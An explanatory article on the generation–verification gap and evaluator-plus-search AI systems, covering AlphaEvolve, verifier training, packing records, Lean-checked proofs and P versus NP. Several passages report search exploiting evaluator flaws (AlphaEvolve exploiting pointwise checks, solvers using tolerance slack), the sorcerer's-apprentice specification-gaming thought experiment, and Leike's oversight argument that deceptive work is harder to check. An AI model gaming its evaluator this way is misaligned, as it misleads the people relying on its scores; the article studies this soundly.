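# The generation–verification gap and the pull toward evaluator-plus-search AI systems

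## Generators, evaluators and the argument from easy checking

The generation–verification gap is the difference between how well or easily one can check solutions to a problem and how well or easily one can produce them. In Sudoku, the usual example, filling in a grid means trying many numbers against many constraints, while checking a finished grid takes a minute. To use this gap, AI engineers have one program, now usually a language model, generate many candidate answers, have a second program score them, and keep the best. This kind of evaluator-plus-search system can find answers that the language model would hardly ever produce on a first try, but it can also find wrong answers that happen to score well. Researchers disagree about how often checking is easier, and about how reliable the scoring program remains under a strong search.

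### Packing eleven hexagons

One packing problem is to find the smallest regular hexagon that holds eleven regular hexagons with sides of length 1 without overlap. A candidate answer consists of 33 numbers (two coordinates and an angle for each piece) plus the side length of the outer hexagon. Good answers are hard to find because a small shift or turn of one piece can push it into a neighbour or through the wall. Checking an answer is routine. Each of the 66 corners must lie on the inner side of all six walls, which takes 396 comparisons, and none of the 55 pairs of pieces may overlap. Two convex shapes don't overlap if and only if a straight line separates them, and for two regular hexagons only six directions need to be tried. *DeltaEvolve* (2026), which describes one system for tasks like this, uses that test.

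The most prominent of these systems is AlphaEvolve, from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, describe its two parts. The generator is a language model that takes some of the better programs so far and rewrites them into new ones. The evaluator is ordinary deterministic code, which the user typically supplies; it runs each program and returns a number. Stripped down to hexagons, the loop has five lines:

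1. Start from any valid packing and call it the best so far.
2. Have the generator propose a new packing, with the best so far in view.
3. Have the evaluator throw the proposal out if pieces overlap or stick out, and otherwise measure the outer side.
4. If that side is shorter than the best so far, keep the proposal in its place.
5. Return to line 2 until the budget runs out.

The starting point can be very crude. *DeltaEvolve* begins with a fixed grid inside an outer hexagon of side 8. The record side length was 3.9434 before AlphaEvolve reduced it to 3.9301. Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems*, expressed the problem as a set of equations and inequalities and reached 3.92451 using general-purpose optimisation software and no language model. A month later, Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2026), in *ImprovEvolve*, improved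 slightly on that result with a language-model system. Erich Friedman's online record table, *Hexagons in Hexagons*, credits both teams. So the generator doesn't have to be a language model, even on a task that AlphaEvolve made famous.

Georgiev and colleagues mostly ran AlphaEvolve in a "search mode", in which the candidates are programs that look for packings. Each program runs for a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and is scored on the best packing it finds. One slow call to the language model can therefore produce a program that runs millions of trials, each taking little compute.

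The easy check shows whether a packing is valid and how large it is, so it can settle which of two packings is better, but not whether either is the smallest possible. For six or more pieces, Berthold and colleagues' software generally could not prove a lower bound higher than the one that follows from area, which for eleven hexagons is √11, or about 3.317. The loop stops when the money runs out, and nobody knows how far its best packing is from the optimum.

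Simpler schemes leave out the feedback in line 2. In best-of-N, the system draws N candidates and keeps the one the evaluator scores highest. In rejection sampling, it draws until the evaluator accepts one, or draws a batch and discards everything the evaluator rejects. Developers use both methods when a system answers questions. They also train models on the candidates that are kept, so that the models later give similar answers without searching. This training is called distillation.

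### Accuracy, computation and labour

Talk of "the gap" often runs together three things that need separating: accuracy, computation, and money or labour.

In the accuracy sense, a model has a gap if it judges answers correctly more often than it gives correct ones. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, use the example of a model that is more reliable on "Is Paris the capital of France?" than on "What is the capital of France?" Because random guessing gets half of all yes/no questions right on average, Davidson and colleagues subtract the score a checker would get by always giving the more common verdict. If nine in ten candidate answers are right, a checker has to be right more than 90% of the time for its adjusted score to be above zero.

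The computation sense of the gap compares the work of finding an answer with the work of checking it. For hexagons, checking takes a few hundred comparisons, while Kravatskiy and colleagues' search took about ten hours on one machine. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, gives adding two 900-digit numbers as a case with almost no gap of this kind, since checking the sum takes about as much work as computing it.

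Wei's example for labour is a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write but which any layperson can quickly try out. He also gives an example where checking takes longer than proposing. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it benefits a general population.

One kind of gap can exist without the others, since checking can improve accuracy even when it takes more computation than solving. In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) had a model check maths solutions by writing out its reasoning. For the same number of solutions, using these checks to choose an answer was more accurate than taking the most common one, so the checks were informative. But the paper counts each check as taking twice as much computation as a solution, so a system that runs 32 checks per solution uses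 64 times as much computation for checking as for solving.

Checks that take little compute can be useless or incomplete. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Song, Zhang and colleagues found that small models gained nothing by filtering their own answers with one-word verdicts, which take almost no compute to produce. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes candidate reading frames, stretches of DNA that might code for a protein, which pass several low-compute tests and fail only under a longer scan. Other checks take a lot of compute but little human time. AlphaEvolve's evaluators, for example, may run for hours on specialised chips without anyone looking at a candidate.

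The amount of work checking takes also depends on who does it and when. An answer key or a good set of test cases takes work once and makes every later check nearly effortless, so Wei recommends preparing them to widen the gap on purpose. By contrast, according to *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026), each reader who wants to verify a scientific paper has to reconstruct an argument that its author structured only once. When checking takes far more resources than generating, a faster generator helps little. *NOVA* (2026), a mathematical treatment of AI-driven discovery, concludes that the pace of discovery then depends mainly on how many checks can be done, and that no universal formula exists for splitting a budget between generating and checking.

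### Measuring the gap

Song and colleagues give the accuracy sense an exact form, though it isn't quite the one the words suggest. Let J(f) be the average score of the answers from a generator f, counting 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let û be the verdicts of a verifier g, and let f[w(û)] stand for the generator's answers after a filter w has removed or down-weighted those with poor verdicts. Then

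gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û)]) − J(f)

which is accuracy after filtering minus accuracy before.

The worked example is a school problem about how much Weng earns for 50 minutes of babysitting at $12 an hour. The generator gives five answers: $10, $10, $6, $10 and $8. Three are right, so J(f) is 60%. The verifier accepts the first two answers and the last one. Two of these three are right, or 66.7%, so the gap is 6.7 percentage points.

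The verifier made two mistakes here. It rejected a correct $10 answer and accepted the $8 answer, a false positive. Its verdicts were right on three of the five answers, or 60%. The generator's success rate was also 60%, so comparing the two rates would show no gap. A verifier that accepted everything would also have been right on three of the five, and its gap under this definition would be zero. The gap defined this way therefore measures how useful the verdicts are for choosing among this particular generator's answers. If the generator gave the same answer every time, no verifier could produce a gap.

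The gap also can't exceed one percentage point when the generator is already 99% accurate, so Song and colleagues use a relative gap as well, which divides the gap by the largest possible improvement. For the babysitting problem, that is 6.7 points out of a possible 40, or about 17%.

The term "generation-verification gap" also has a second definition, with roughly the opposite sense. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the share of problems on which at least one of K candidates is right, minus the share on which the system picks a right one. A large gap is bad under this definition, because it means the system is failing to pick correct answers that are among its candidates. In the babysitting problem, a perfect verifier would reduce this gap to zero and raise the one in *Mind the Gap* to 40 points.

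### When the criterion is the problem

A sound verifier never accepts a candidate that violates the stated criterion, so it would have caught the $8. But soundness doesn't help when the criterion leaves out something people wanted. One form of this problem is edge instantiation, where an extreme solution satisfies the stated criterion but the criterion's author would reject it.

The Alignment Forum's article *edge instantiation* illustrates the problem with the story of the sorcerer's apprentice. Someone tells an artificial agent to fill a cauldron, meaning about four buckets of water. If the agent's score rises with the amount of water, 4,000 buckets score higher than four, and the agent floods the workplace. The designer could cap the score, giving 1 for at least four buckets and 0 otherwise. But the agent can still raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by building helpers that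 keep refilling the cauldron in case the first filling fails. The floor still gets wet, because neither score takes it into account. The article credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the underlying point that maximising some aspects of a solution tends to push the unconstrained aspects to extreme values.

The story is a thought experiment, and the article presents the pattern as a hypothesis about advanced agents. Hexagon packing is unlikely to show the pattern because someone who asks for the smallest valid packing wants exactly that, while most requests leave out much more of what the person wants.

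### The argument in five steps

With these terms in place, the argument that connects easy checking to exploitable AI systems goes like this:

1. Checking a solution is easier than producing one.
2. So pairing a generator with an evaluator, and searching for candidates that score well, is a cheap way to get better answers.
3. So developers who compete on results adopt evaluator-plus-search systems.
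4. Evaluators are imperfect. They accept some candidates they should reject, or they measure only part of what people want.
5. Search finds the imperfections, because a candidate that scores well by mistake goes through the filter just like one that scores well on merit.

If all five hold, competition draws developers towards systems that exploit the errors of their own evaluators.

Packing problems supply small instances of most of this. On cheapness, Sander (2026), in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, rebuilt a loop like AlphaEvolve's in about 400 lines of Python and ran it overnight on a consumer PC. It came away with ten circle-packing records for $27.72 in language-model costs. (The simple solver that Sander started from had already beaten all ten old records before the language model proposed anything; the loop then raised the total score by about 1%.)

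Search can also exploit imperfect evaluators. Optimisation software typically lets a solution violate a constraint by a relative margin of about one in a million. Berthold and colleagues warn that solvers tend to use up this slack to improve the score. They re-checked every packing with zero tolerance because some of their own improvements were about that size. A solver doesn't need any intent to cheat for this to happen, since using the slack raises the score and the search favours higher scores. Georgiev and colleagues found the same problem with a more inventive generator, AlphaEvolve, which sometimes exploited the approximation when an evaluator tested a condition such as positivity only at separate points.

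Critics dispute every step of the argument. Some deny that checking is easier, either in principle or for whole classes of task. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), for example, allows that verification may be as complex as generation or more so. Others accept that checking is easier but dispute that the pairing takes little computation, because the evaluator's own computation must be counted. That computation can grow with difficulty. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), which describes a model that both writes and checks proofs, reports putting more computation into checking as proofs became harder to verify. A separate group objects to grader-optimisers, agents whose aim is a high score from an evaluator. These critics accept that evaluators are imperfect and that search finds the flaws, but they reject the inference in step 2 from easy checking to a design built around the evaluator's score.

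The claim about competition faces two opposing objections. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating work is falling much faster than the cost of having people verify it, which puts firms under pressure to deploy without verification. If so, competition may favour firms that skip the evaluator. The other objection is that customers abandon systems whose evaluators are easy to fool, so competition drives those systems out of the market.

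Advocates of evaluator-plus-search designs accept the first three steps but dispute the fourth, at least for well-chosen tasks. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify, and one of his conditions for easy verification is that the score closely tracks real quality. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) requires a verifier to be sound (in the looser sense that its acceptances track the truth), use few resources, and remain robust when a generator trains against it. By that test, only formal settings such as proof checking, program execution and the rules of games qualify today, while human raters and learned judges fail under enough pressure. The main dispute over step 5 is how much pressure is enough, since a moderate search may gain more from good candidates than it loses to false positives.

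## The case that easy checking makes evaluator-plus-search designs pay

An early test of step 2, the claim that pairing a generator with an evaluator is an efficient way to get better answers, used school maths. Language models at the time could imitate the style of a worked solution but often made a mistake partway through, which ruined everything after it. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) estimated that, if the trend they measured continued, a model would need about 10^16 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to solve 80% of their problems through size alone. Their largest model had 175 billion, roughly 57,000 times fewer, so they trained a second model to recognise correct solutions.

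### A hundred tries at a school problem

Contractors wrote 8,500 word problems with worked answers, each taking two to eight steps of simple arithmetic. Cobbe and colleagues set 1,000 aside for testing and briefly trained a generator on the rest. The generator then wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and a program marked a solution correct if its final number matched the answer key. From these roughly 750,000 marked solutions, the verifier learned to estimate the probability that a solution is right. For each new problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one to which the verifier gave the highest probability (best-of-N with N = 100).

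The generator's training was kept short because more training made its guesses too alike. Its single best guess kept improving, but the chance that at least one of 100 guesses was right fell sharply, so the verifier more often had no correct answer to pick.

With the verifier, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once, a gain about equal to making the model 30 times larger. In a summary of the work, OpenAI reported that the system scored 55% on a set of problems where a small sample of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%. Current models solve nearly all such problems on the first try, so the work now matters for its method.

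The system used smaller models but didn't reduce the computation per question. If computation grows in proportion to model size, writing and judging 100 solutions with the small models takes around seven times as much computation as writing one answer with the large one. The system also needed many training problems, because with few the verifier memorised final answers and didn't help.

Cobbe and colleagues also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. They suspected that the verifier often relied on coarse cues to tell a given generator's good solutions from its bad ones. Accuracy rose up to about 400 candidates per problem and then fell, which they attributed to the search finding wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly. Taking a vote among the top-ranked solutions helped. The best number of voters was three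 to five with 100 candidates and about 30 with 3,200.

### Wei's law and the work done beforehand

Checking was easy in that experiment largely because people had already solved each problem once. With their answers as a key, marking a hundred machine solutions took almost no further effort. Wei recommends preparing answer keys and test cases for this reason in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), but preparation doesn't always make checking effortless. For the request "Name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous Dutch players would help, but the checker would still have to look up many answers.

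Wei's law, that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify, rests on a claim about training: the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He names five properties that make a task verifiable:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The score tracks the real quality of a solution closely.
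5. The score shows how good a solution is, so that one can rank many of them.

Packing hexagons has all five. A mathematical proof lacks the last, since it is either valid or not. Wei points out, though, that averaging pass/fail results over many problems gives a graded score. He explains the law by arguing that a neural network learns most when it gets many corrections and each carries a lot of information. A check that takes seconds allows thousands of corrections in the time one clinical trial takes.

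Wei's evidence is the record of AI benchmarks. Nearly all of them have the first four properties, and AI has gone on to solve most of them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because researchers choose benchmarks that are easy to score. The record therefore includes few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison, and it would be difficult to tell whether AI had succeeded on such tasks. The law is also about training, and the evaluator can be removed once training ends. Keeping an evaluator in the loop while the system is in use needs a further argument, which Wei supplies with the case where someone wants the answer to one valuable unsolved problem. In that case, it doesn't matter whether the system learns anything that carries over to other problems, and the user wants a search fitted to that one score.

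### Leike's argument from bug reports

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued more broadly in a 2022 essay, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, that evaluation is easier than generation in most areas of life, including research. He was thinking of supervision, reasoning that if people can judge work they couldn't have produced, they can use AI systems for AI safety research and spend their own time checking it.

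His examples run from formal problems to shopping. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and buyers can compare smartphones they could never build. Employers judge their staff's work in a small fraction of the time it takes to do, and promoting and firing people would be a waste of effort if those judgements carried no information. Where buyers can't judge quality, as with nutritional supplements, poor products fill the market.

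The essay gives numbers for one case, the reviewing of papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. A paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours or more to write, while four reviews of three hours each take 12. When two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree about 62% of the time, so the figure Leike calls incredibly high is about 15 points above chance. Reviewers can also agree and be wrong. Still, the result shows that 12 hours of reviewing yields some information about 1,000 hours of work, which is enough for the argument.

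The clearest example is in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, where Leike imagines a language model that has written a whole code base with subtle bugs. A human reviewer would probably miss them. But if a second model reports that a certain input makes a certain line do something the author didn't intend, the reviewer can trace that input through that line and confirm or dismiss the report, which is far easier than finding the bug. There was some experimental support for this. According to the essay, people given model-written critiques found 50% more flaws than people working alone.

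The reviewer can easily confirm a bug that someone has pointed out. Establishing that no bugs remain is harder, because the second model must have found them all, and Leike says in the talk that it might not. His essay lists further exceptions. It is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a squiggle is your signature, and easier to encrypt a picture of a dog than to tell whether some data is an encrypted picture of a dog. Work designed to deceive may be much harder to check than honest work. If the code might be dangerous to run, Leike thinks rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it.

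### What an accepted answer is worth

Some simple probability shows when the pairing pays. Suppose each answer from the generator is right with probability p. The evaluator accepts a right answer with probability t, its true-positive rate, and accepts a wrong one with probability f, its false-positive rate. A draw is then both right and accepted with probability pt, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. Among accepted answers, the share that are right is

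pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

An evaluator with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 gives the correct verdict nine times in ten. If the generator is right 20% of the time (p = 0.2), then 1,000 draws contain 200 right answers, of which the evaluator accepts 180, and 800 wrong ones, of which it accepts 80. So 180 of the 260 accepted answers are right, or 69%. On a harder problem with p = 0.01, 1,000 draws contain 10 right answers, of which the evaluator accepts 9, and 990 wrong ones, of which it accepts 99. Now only 9 of the 108 accepted answers are right, or 8%. The evaluator's error rates haven't changed, but there are so many more wrong answers than right ones that most of the answers it accepts are wrong.

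The cost side is shorter. If one draw costs g and one check costs v, and it takes 1/(pt) draws on average to get an answer that is both right and accepted, then each such answer costs

(g + v) / (pt)

The false-positive rate doesn't appear in this formula. The table shows both results for t = 0.9.

| Generator's success rate p | Accepted answers that are right, f = 0.1 | f = 0.001 | f = 0 | Draws per right accepted answer |
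|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 69% | 99.6% | 100% | 5.6 |
| 1% | 8% | 90% | 100% | 111 |
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 8% | 100% | 11,111 |

In the last row, if a draw and its check together cost one cent, a right answer costs $111. With a sound verifier there is no further cost, since any accepted answer meets the criterion and the search can stop at the first one. With f = 0.1, about 1,100 wrong answers pass along with the right one, which then has to be found by other means. If a person does this, the labour will cost far more than the computation.

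Sound verifiers are especially valuable on hard problems. For 90% of accepted answers to be correct, an evaluator that accepts 90% of correct answers needs a false-positive rate of about a tenth of the generator's success rate, which falls as problems get harder. If the generator succeeds once in a million tries, the evaluator can accept only about one in ten million wrong answers. Few human or learned judges come close to that. A sound verifier never accepts a wrong answer, so a developer can make up for a generator that almost always fails by paying for more samples.

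Rejecting right answers does much less harm than accepting wrong ones. Halving t doubles the compute needed per right answer but, when f is zero, doesn't change reliability. A designer who has to choose should therefore prefer a strict evaluator to a lenient one, especially for harder problems.

The formulas assume that p is above zero and that t and f stay fixed. If p is zero, the generator never produces the right answer, so more searching won't find it. And f, the false-positive rate, can rise when a search learns from the scores.

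### AlphaEvolve in more detail

Most blind draws fail when p is small, so the better systems use the evaluator's scores to raise p as they go. The five-line loop for packing hexagons did this by keeping the best answer found so far. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with much richer feedback.

Besides the evaluator, the user supplies a working program to start from, which can be simple, and marks the parts AlphaEvolve may change. In each round, AlphaEvolve draws a "parent" program and a few others for inspiration from a database of earlier attempts. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and any background the user has provided, such as equations or a research paper. A language model then proposes edits, each consisting of a passage of code to find and its replacement. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, runs and scores the new program, and adds it to the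 database, where it may become a parent in a later round.

Most proposals are bad, so testing them all in full would be wasteful. The user can instead order the tests by difficulty, so that a program reaches the compute-intensive ones only after doing well on the easy ones. This lowers the average v in the cost formula, which matters because a full evaluation can take around 100 hours of computing time. The original version also used two language models, a fast one to produce many ideas and a stronger one to produce occasional better ones. If the scoring function misses something the user cares about, such as simplicity, another language model can grade that too, though this reintroduces an unsound judge.

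Novikov and colleagues tried the system on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49, and nobody had improved on it in this setting for 56 years. The system also set a record in 11 dimensions by arranging 593 spheres, without overlap, so that they all touch a central sphere of the same size.

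The practical results support the economic case better than the mathematical results do. According to Google DeepMind's announcement *AlphaEvolve* (2025), a scheduling rule found by AlphaEvolve recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide, and had been in use for over a year. AlphaEvolve also sped up a central part of the code for training Gemini, Google's language model, by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. Work of this sort had taken experts weeks and now took days of automated experiments. These are Google's own figures, but they concern quantities that it measures routinely and has good reason to measure accurately. Google Cloud has since begun selling AlphaEvolve to customers in a private preview. Digital Today, reporting on the system's first year, describes a redesign of a cache policy (the rule for what a computer keeps in fast memory) that took two days,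 where a team of people might need months.

Georgiev and colleagues compared a strong language model with one that was 15 to 30 times cheaper per word. On one fairly easy problem about functions, the cheaper model needed roughly twice as many calls, so it cost far less overall, and it beat the published record for a few dollars. On a harder problem about sets of points, it never reached the most elaborate constructions. A cheaper generator lowers g but also lowers p, and on hard problems p can fall much faster than g.

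They also found support for the fifth property on Wei's list. One problem asks for an arrangement of cylinders in which every pair touches. The obvious score is the number of touching pairs, but it stays the same while two cylinders move closer together without meeting. The search worked better and faster with a score based on the distances between cylinders, which let it measure progress at every step.

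Somebody has to devise such a score, and the cost formula leaves that work out. Georgiev and colleagues report that preparation usually took at most a few hours per problem. But their group included people who had built the system and leading experts on the mathematics, and they report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when a subject expert used it. In one experiment, it failed to find a construction of a certain size until it was told that one was possible. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would steer the system towards valid solutions. Part of that effort goes into closing loopholes that the search would otherwise exploit. Months of expert time can still be worthwhile when the result runs in every data centre Google owns, but would be hard to justify for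 a single small improvement.

A good score isn't always proof, either. For one family of problems, Georgiev and colleagues wanted a construction that works for infinitely many primes, but the evaluator could test only some of them. They gave AlphaEvolve's construction to a second AI system, which wrote a proof that it works in general. In one case, they gave that proof to a third system, which turned it into a form that a computer can check. This last step worked only for the simplest proofs, so they had to check the others by hand.

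### Teams of agents and a proof checker

Within a year AI systems were producing computer-checked proofs on a far larger scale, using Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A proof in Lean spells out every logical step, and a small core program, the kernel, accepts it only if each step follows from the ones before. Lean is about as close to a sound verifier as anything in practical use, but only one of the two big proof efforts of 2026 used a generator that searched against Lean's checks. The other, more famous effort found its proof before Lean was involved, according to its makers.

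OpenAI's system proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, allow a fluid that starts at rest to reach infinite speed in a finite time under a smooth outside force. This settled one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions that carry a million dollars each. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how staff gave several versions of the problem to different groups of AI agents. Some tried to prove that fluids always stay smooth, and others tried to prove the opposite. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the web and send messages within their group. After about 100 of them solved a related problem without viscosity in about 50 hours, staff moved agents over from the other prize problems and gave them that solution to build on. Staff also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful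 ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once and produced the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Lean appears in the account only after that, when another model, GPT-6 Astra, spent 17 more hours translating the proof into Lean and checking it. During the search, the agents, Codex and OpenAI's staff chose which ideas to pursue, and none of them was a sound judge.

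Lean was still very useful at the end. Judging by past attempts, a claimed solution to a problem that has resisted mathematicians for decades is almost certainly wrong, which puts it in the bottom row of the table. An expert's quick reading could not overcome those odds, but a proof accepted by Lean does so at once. According to Quanta Magazine, the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. The check also made mistakes in the earlier, softer judgements less serious, because a bad idea that survived them would waste computation but would not end up as a false theorem.

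*OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost of this work in the "millions of dollars". The agents that worked on Navier–Stokes wrote about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The software developer Simon Willison estimated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million. Checking was also substantial work, taking 17 hours, or about a fifth as long as the search. Most proofs aren't written in a form that Lean can read, and producing such a version is itself a hard generation task.

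Anthropic took on that task in August 2026. Its model Claude wrote the first complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995, and Claude followed a later, simplified version, but nobody had filled in every step before. Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents finished in 11 days and wrote about six billion tokens, with only occasional remarks from people about what to do next.

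Lean was part of the search from the first day. The agents worked on Prove2Me, a platform that organises a project as a tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs (DAPLab, 2026; two of the platform's builders belong to this research group). An agent would pick an open statement and try to prove it, assuming that the statements below it in the tree were true. Lean then accepted or rejected the proof. Each acceptance permanently settled that step, so other agents could build on it without rereading the proof. The number of proved statements also gave the agents a measure of partial progress on a problem that is ultimately either solved or unsolved. Earlier attempts without the platform had failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively.

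Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* is a diary of a run that combined two evaluators, Lean and the agents themselves. Lean determined what counted as proved but couldn't determine which statements were worth proving, so the agents used their own judgement for that. Before work began on a new statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true as written, because trying to prove a false statement would waste hours. These reviewers made mistakes. On the last day, one agent passed a false statement because it had argued a case instead of computing it. Another agent did the computation and found a counterexample before work on the proof had started.

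Some checks came only after the run. Prove2Me had tested each proof separately, against only the statements it relied on, so a set of proofs could pass and still be invalid as a whole, for instance if two statements each relied on the other. The day after the last proof was finished, the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform, and the next day they built them as a single project that would fail if the final theorem rested on any gap or extra assumption. Another program confirmed that the theorem proved was the intended one. Finally, they ran everything through a second, independently written version of Lean's kernel. This precaution is reasonable because even Lean's false-positive rate isn't exactly zero. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since fixed, that let Lean accept a bogus proof of this same theorem.

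The proof took far less computation to check than to write. A full build takes just under six hours on one machine with 96 processor cores, while dozens of agents took 11 days to write the proof. The checker's soundness mattered even more than its speed. If each of the 29,511 theorems had carried an independent one-in-10,000 chance of being wrong, which would be excellent by the standards of human refereeing, the chance that all of them were right would have been about 5%.

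Anthropic reports that many of Claude's recent mathematical results were being formalized in Lean while Claude was still working on the proofs, and that Claude seems to use the partial formal proofs to test its ideas, much as it uses numerical simulations. For one such result, connected with the Riemann zeta function, Anthropic says that other copies of Claude reviewed the argument, looked for counterexamples and proved the result again from scratch. Two of the company's mathematicians then examined it while Claude and a third employee produced the Lean version.

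## The dispute over whether checking is easier in principle

Packing problems and Lean proofs show that checking is easier than producing for some tasks. Step 1 of the argument makes a more general claim, and its defenders often appeal to computational complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how much computation a problem needs. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, draws on this theory for the principle that verifying a solution is easier than finding one, and uses the principle to motivate a way of supervising AI systems more capable than people. Complexity theory contains a famous conjecture similar to this principle, but it is unproven and covers only problems whose solutions are easy to check.

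### Witnesses and the class NP

Complexity theorists call a method efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³ for an input of length n. The class P contains the yes/no problems that a program can answer in polynomial time. The class NP contains the yes/no problems in which every "yes" has a short witness, which is evidence that a program can check in polynomial time, and nothing passes the check when the answer is "no". For the question of whether a Sudoku grid of any size has a solution, the witness is the completed grid.

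The standard example is 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem has n true-or-false variables and a list of clauses. Each clause gives three conditions, at least one of which must hold, such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. With three variables, there are eight possible assignments and eight possible clauses that mention all three variables, and each clause rules out exactly one assignment. If the list contains seven of these clauses, one assignment survives. That assignment is the witness, since anyone can check it against the seven clauses. If the list contains all eight clauses, the answer is no, but no single assignment shows this, so one has to show that all eight assignments fail.

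In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, Cook (2024) describes the P versus NP problem as the question of whether every problem that can be verified in polynomial time can also be solved in polynomial time. Everything in P is also in NP, because a program that can answer a question without help can ignore the witness, the evidence supplied for checking the answer. Whether everything in NP is also in P is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and most researchers believe that it isn't. If they are right, solving 3-SAT takes more than polynomial time. This is because any NP problem can be rewritten as a 3-SAT problem that is only polynomially longer, so an efficient method for 3-SAT would solve everything in NP efficiently.

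*Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post by a specialist on the blog Computational Complexity, predicts that neither people nor machines will settle whether P equals NP in the writer's lifetime. One reason it gives is that an efficient algorithm could be very strange. Suppose someone wants to know whether a network contains k points that are all linked to one another. For all anyone knows in advance, a peculiar numerical test on the network's eigenvalues (numbers computed from its table of links) might give the answer without searching for the k points. That particular test doesn't work, but a proof that P and NP differ has to rule out every other efficient test as well. A commenter objects that Alan Turing's proof about the halting problem, discussed below, also rules out infinitely many algorithms in just a few lines. Another commenter replies that Turing's proof sets no limit on running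 time, and that such a limit makes the task much harder.

The same post says that researchers can't even rule out a quadratic-time algorithm (about n² steps) for SAT, the general form of 3-SAT. So for the best-known problem in NP, the expected gap between finding and checking a solution is almost entirely conjecture.

The conjecture is also about how the time needed to solve the worst cases grows with problem size, so it gives little guidance on a particular problem of a particular size. Computational Complexity observes that AI and other advances in computing already deliver most of the benefits people would get from P = NP, while cryptographic codes remain unbroken.

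### The refutation of October 2026

Many complexity theorists used to assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP. It held that 3-SAT needs exponential time, meaning that for some constant c greater than 1, every method takes at least about cⁿ steps on the hardest problems with n variables. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released a refutation that its AI had found, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), the refutation came with a machine-checked Lean proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic also published a refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026). An internal Claude model had found the core of it with no human input.

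For any c above 1, however close to 1, the new algorithms take fewer than cⁿ steps once n is large enough. That can still be much slower than polynomial time. For a problem with 1,000 variables and 4,000 clauses, checking a proposed assignment takes at most 12,000 look-ups. Trying every assignment takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰¹, and a method that needs 1.3ⁿ steps takes about 10¹¹⁴. A running time of 2 to the power n/log₂n grows more slowly than exponential, though it is not necessarily that of the new algorithms. It comes to about 10³⁰ steps, which would take a computer performing a billion billion steps per second over 30,000 years. A polynomial method taking n³ steps would need a billion steps, which an ordinary laptop can do in seconds.

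The improvement carries over to some other problems. One is colouring the n points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. This can be written as a 3-SAT problem with 3n variables, one for each pairing of a point with a colour. A time that is less than exponential in 3n is also less than exponential in n, so the colouring problem now takes less than exponential time too. But rewriting another problem might turn an input of length n into a 3-SAT problem with n² variables, and a time that is less than exponential in n² can still be far more than exponential in n. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would still take polynomial time after that kind of expansion, which is why it would settle P versus NP and the October result doesn't.

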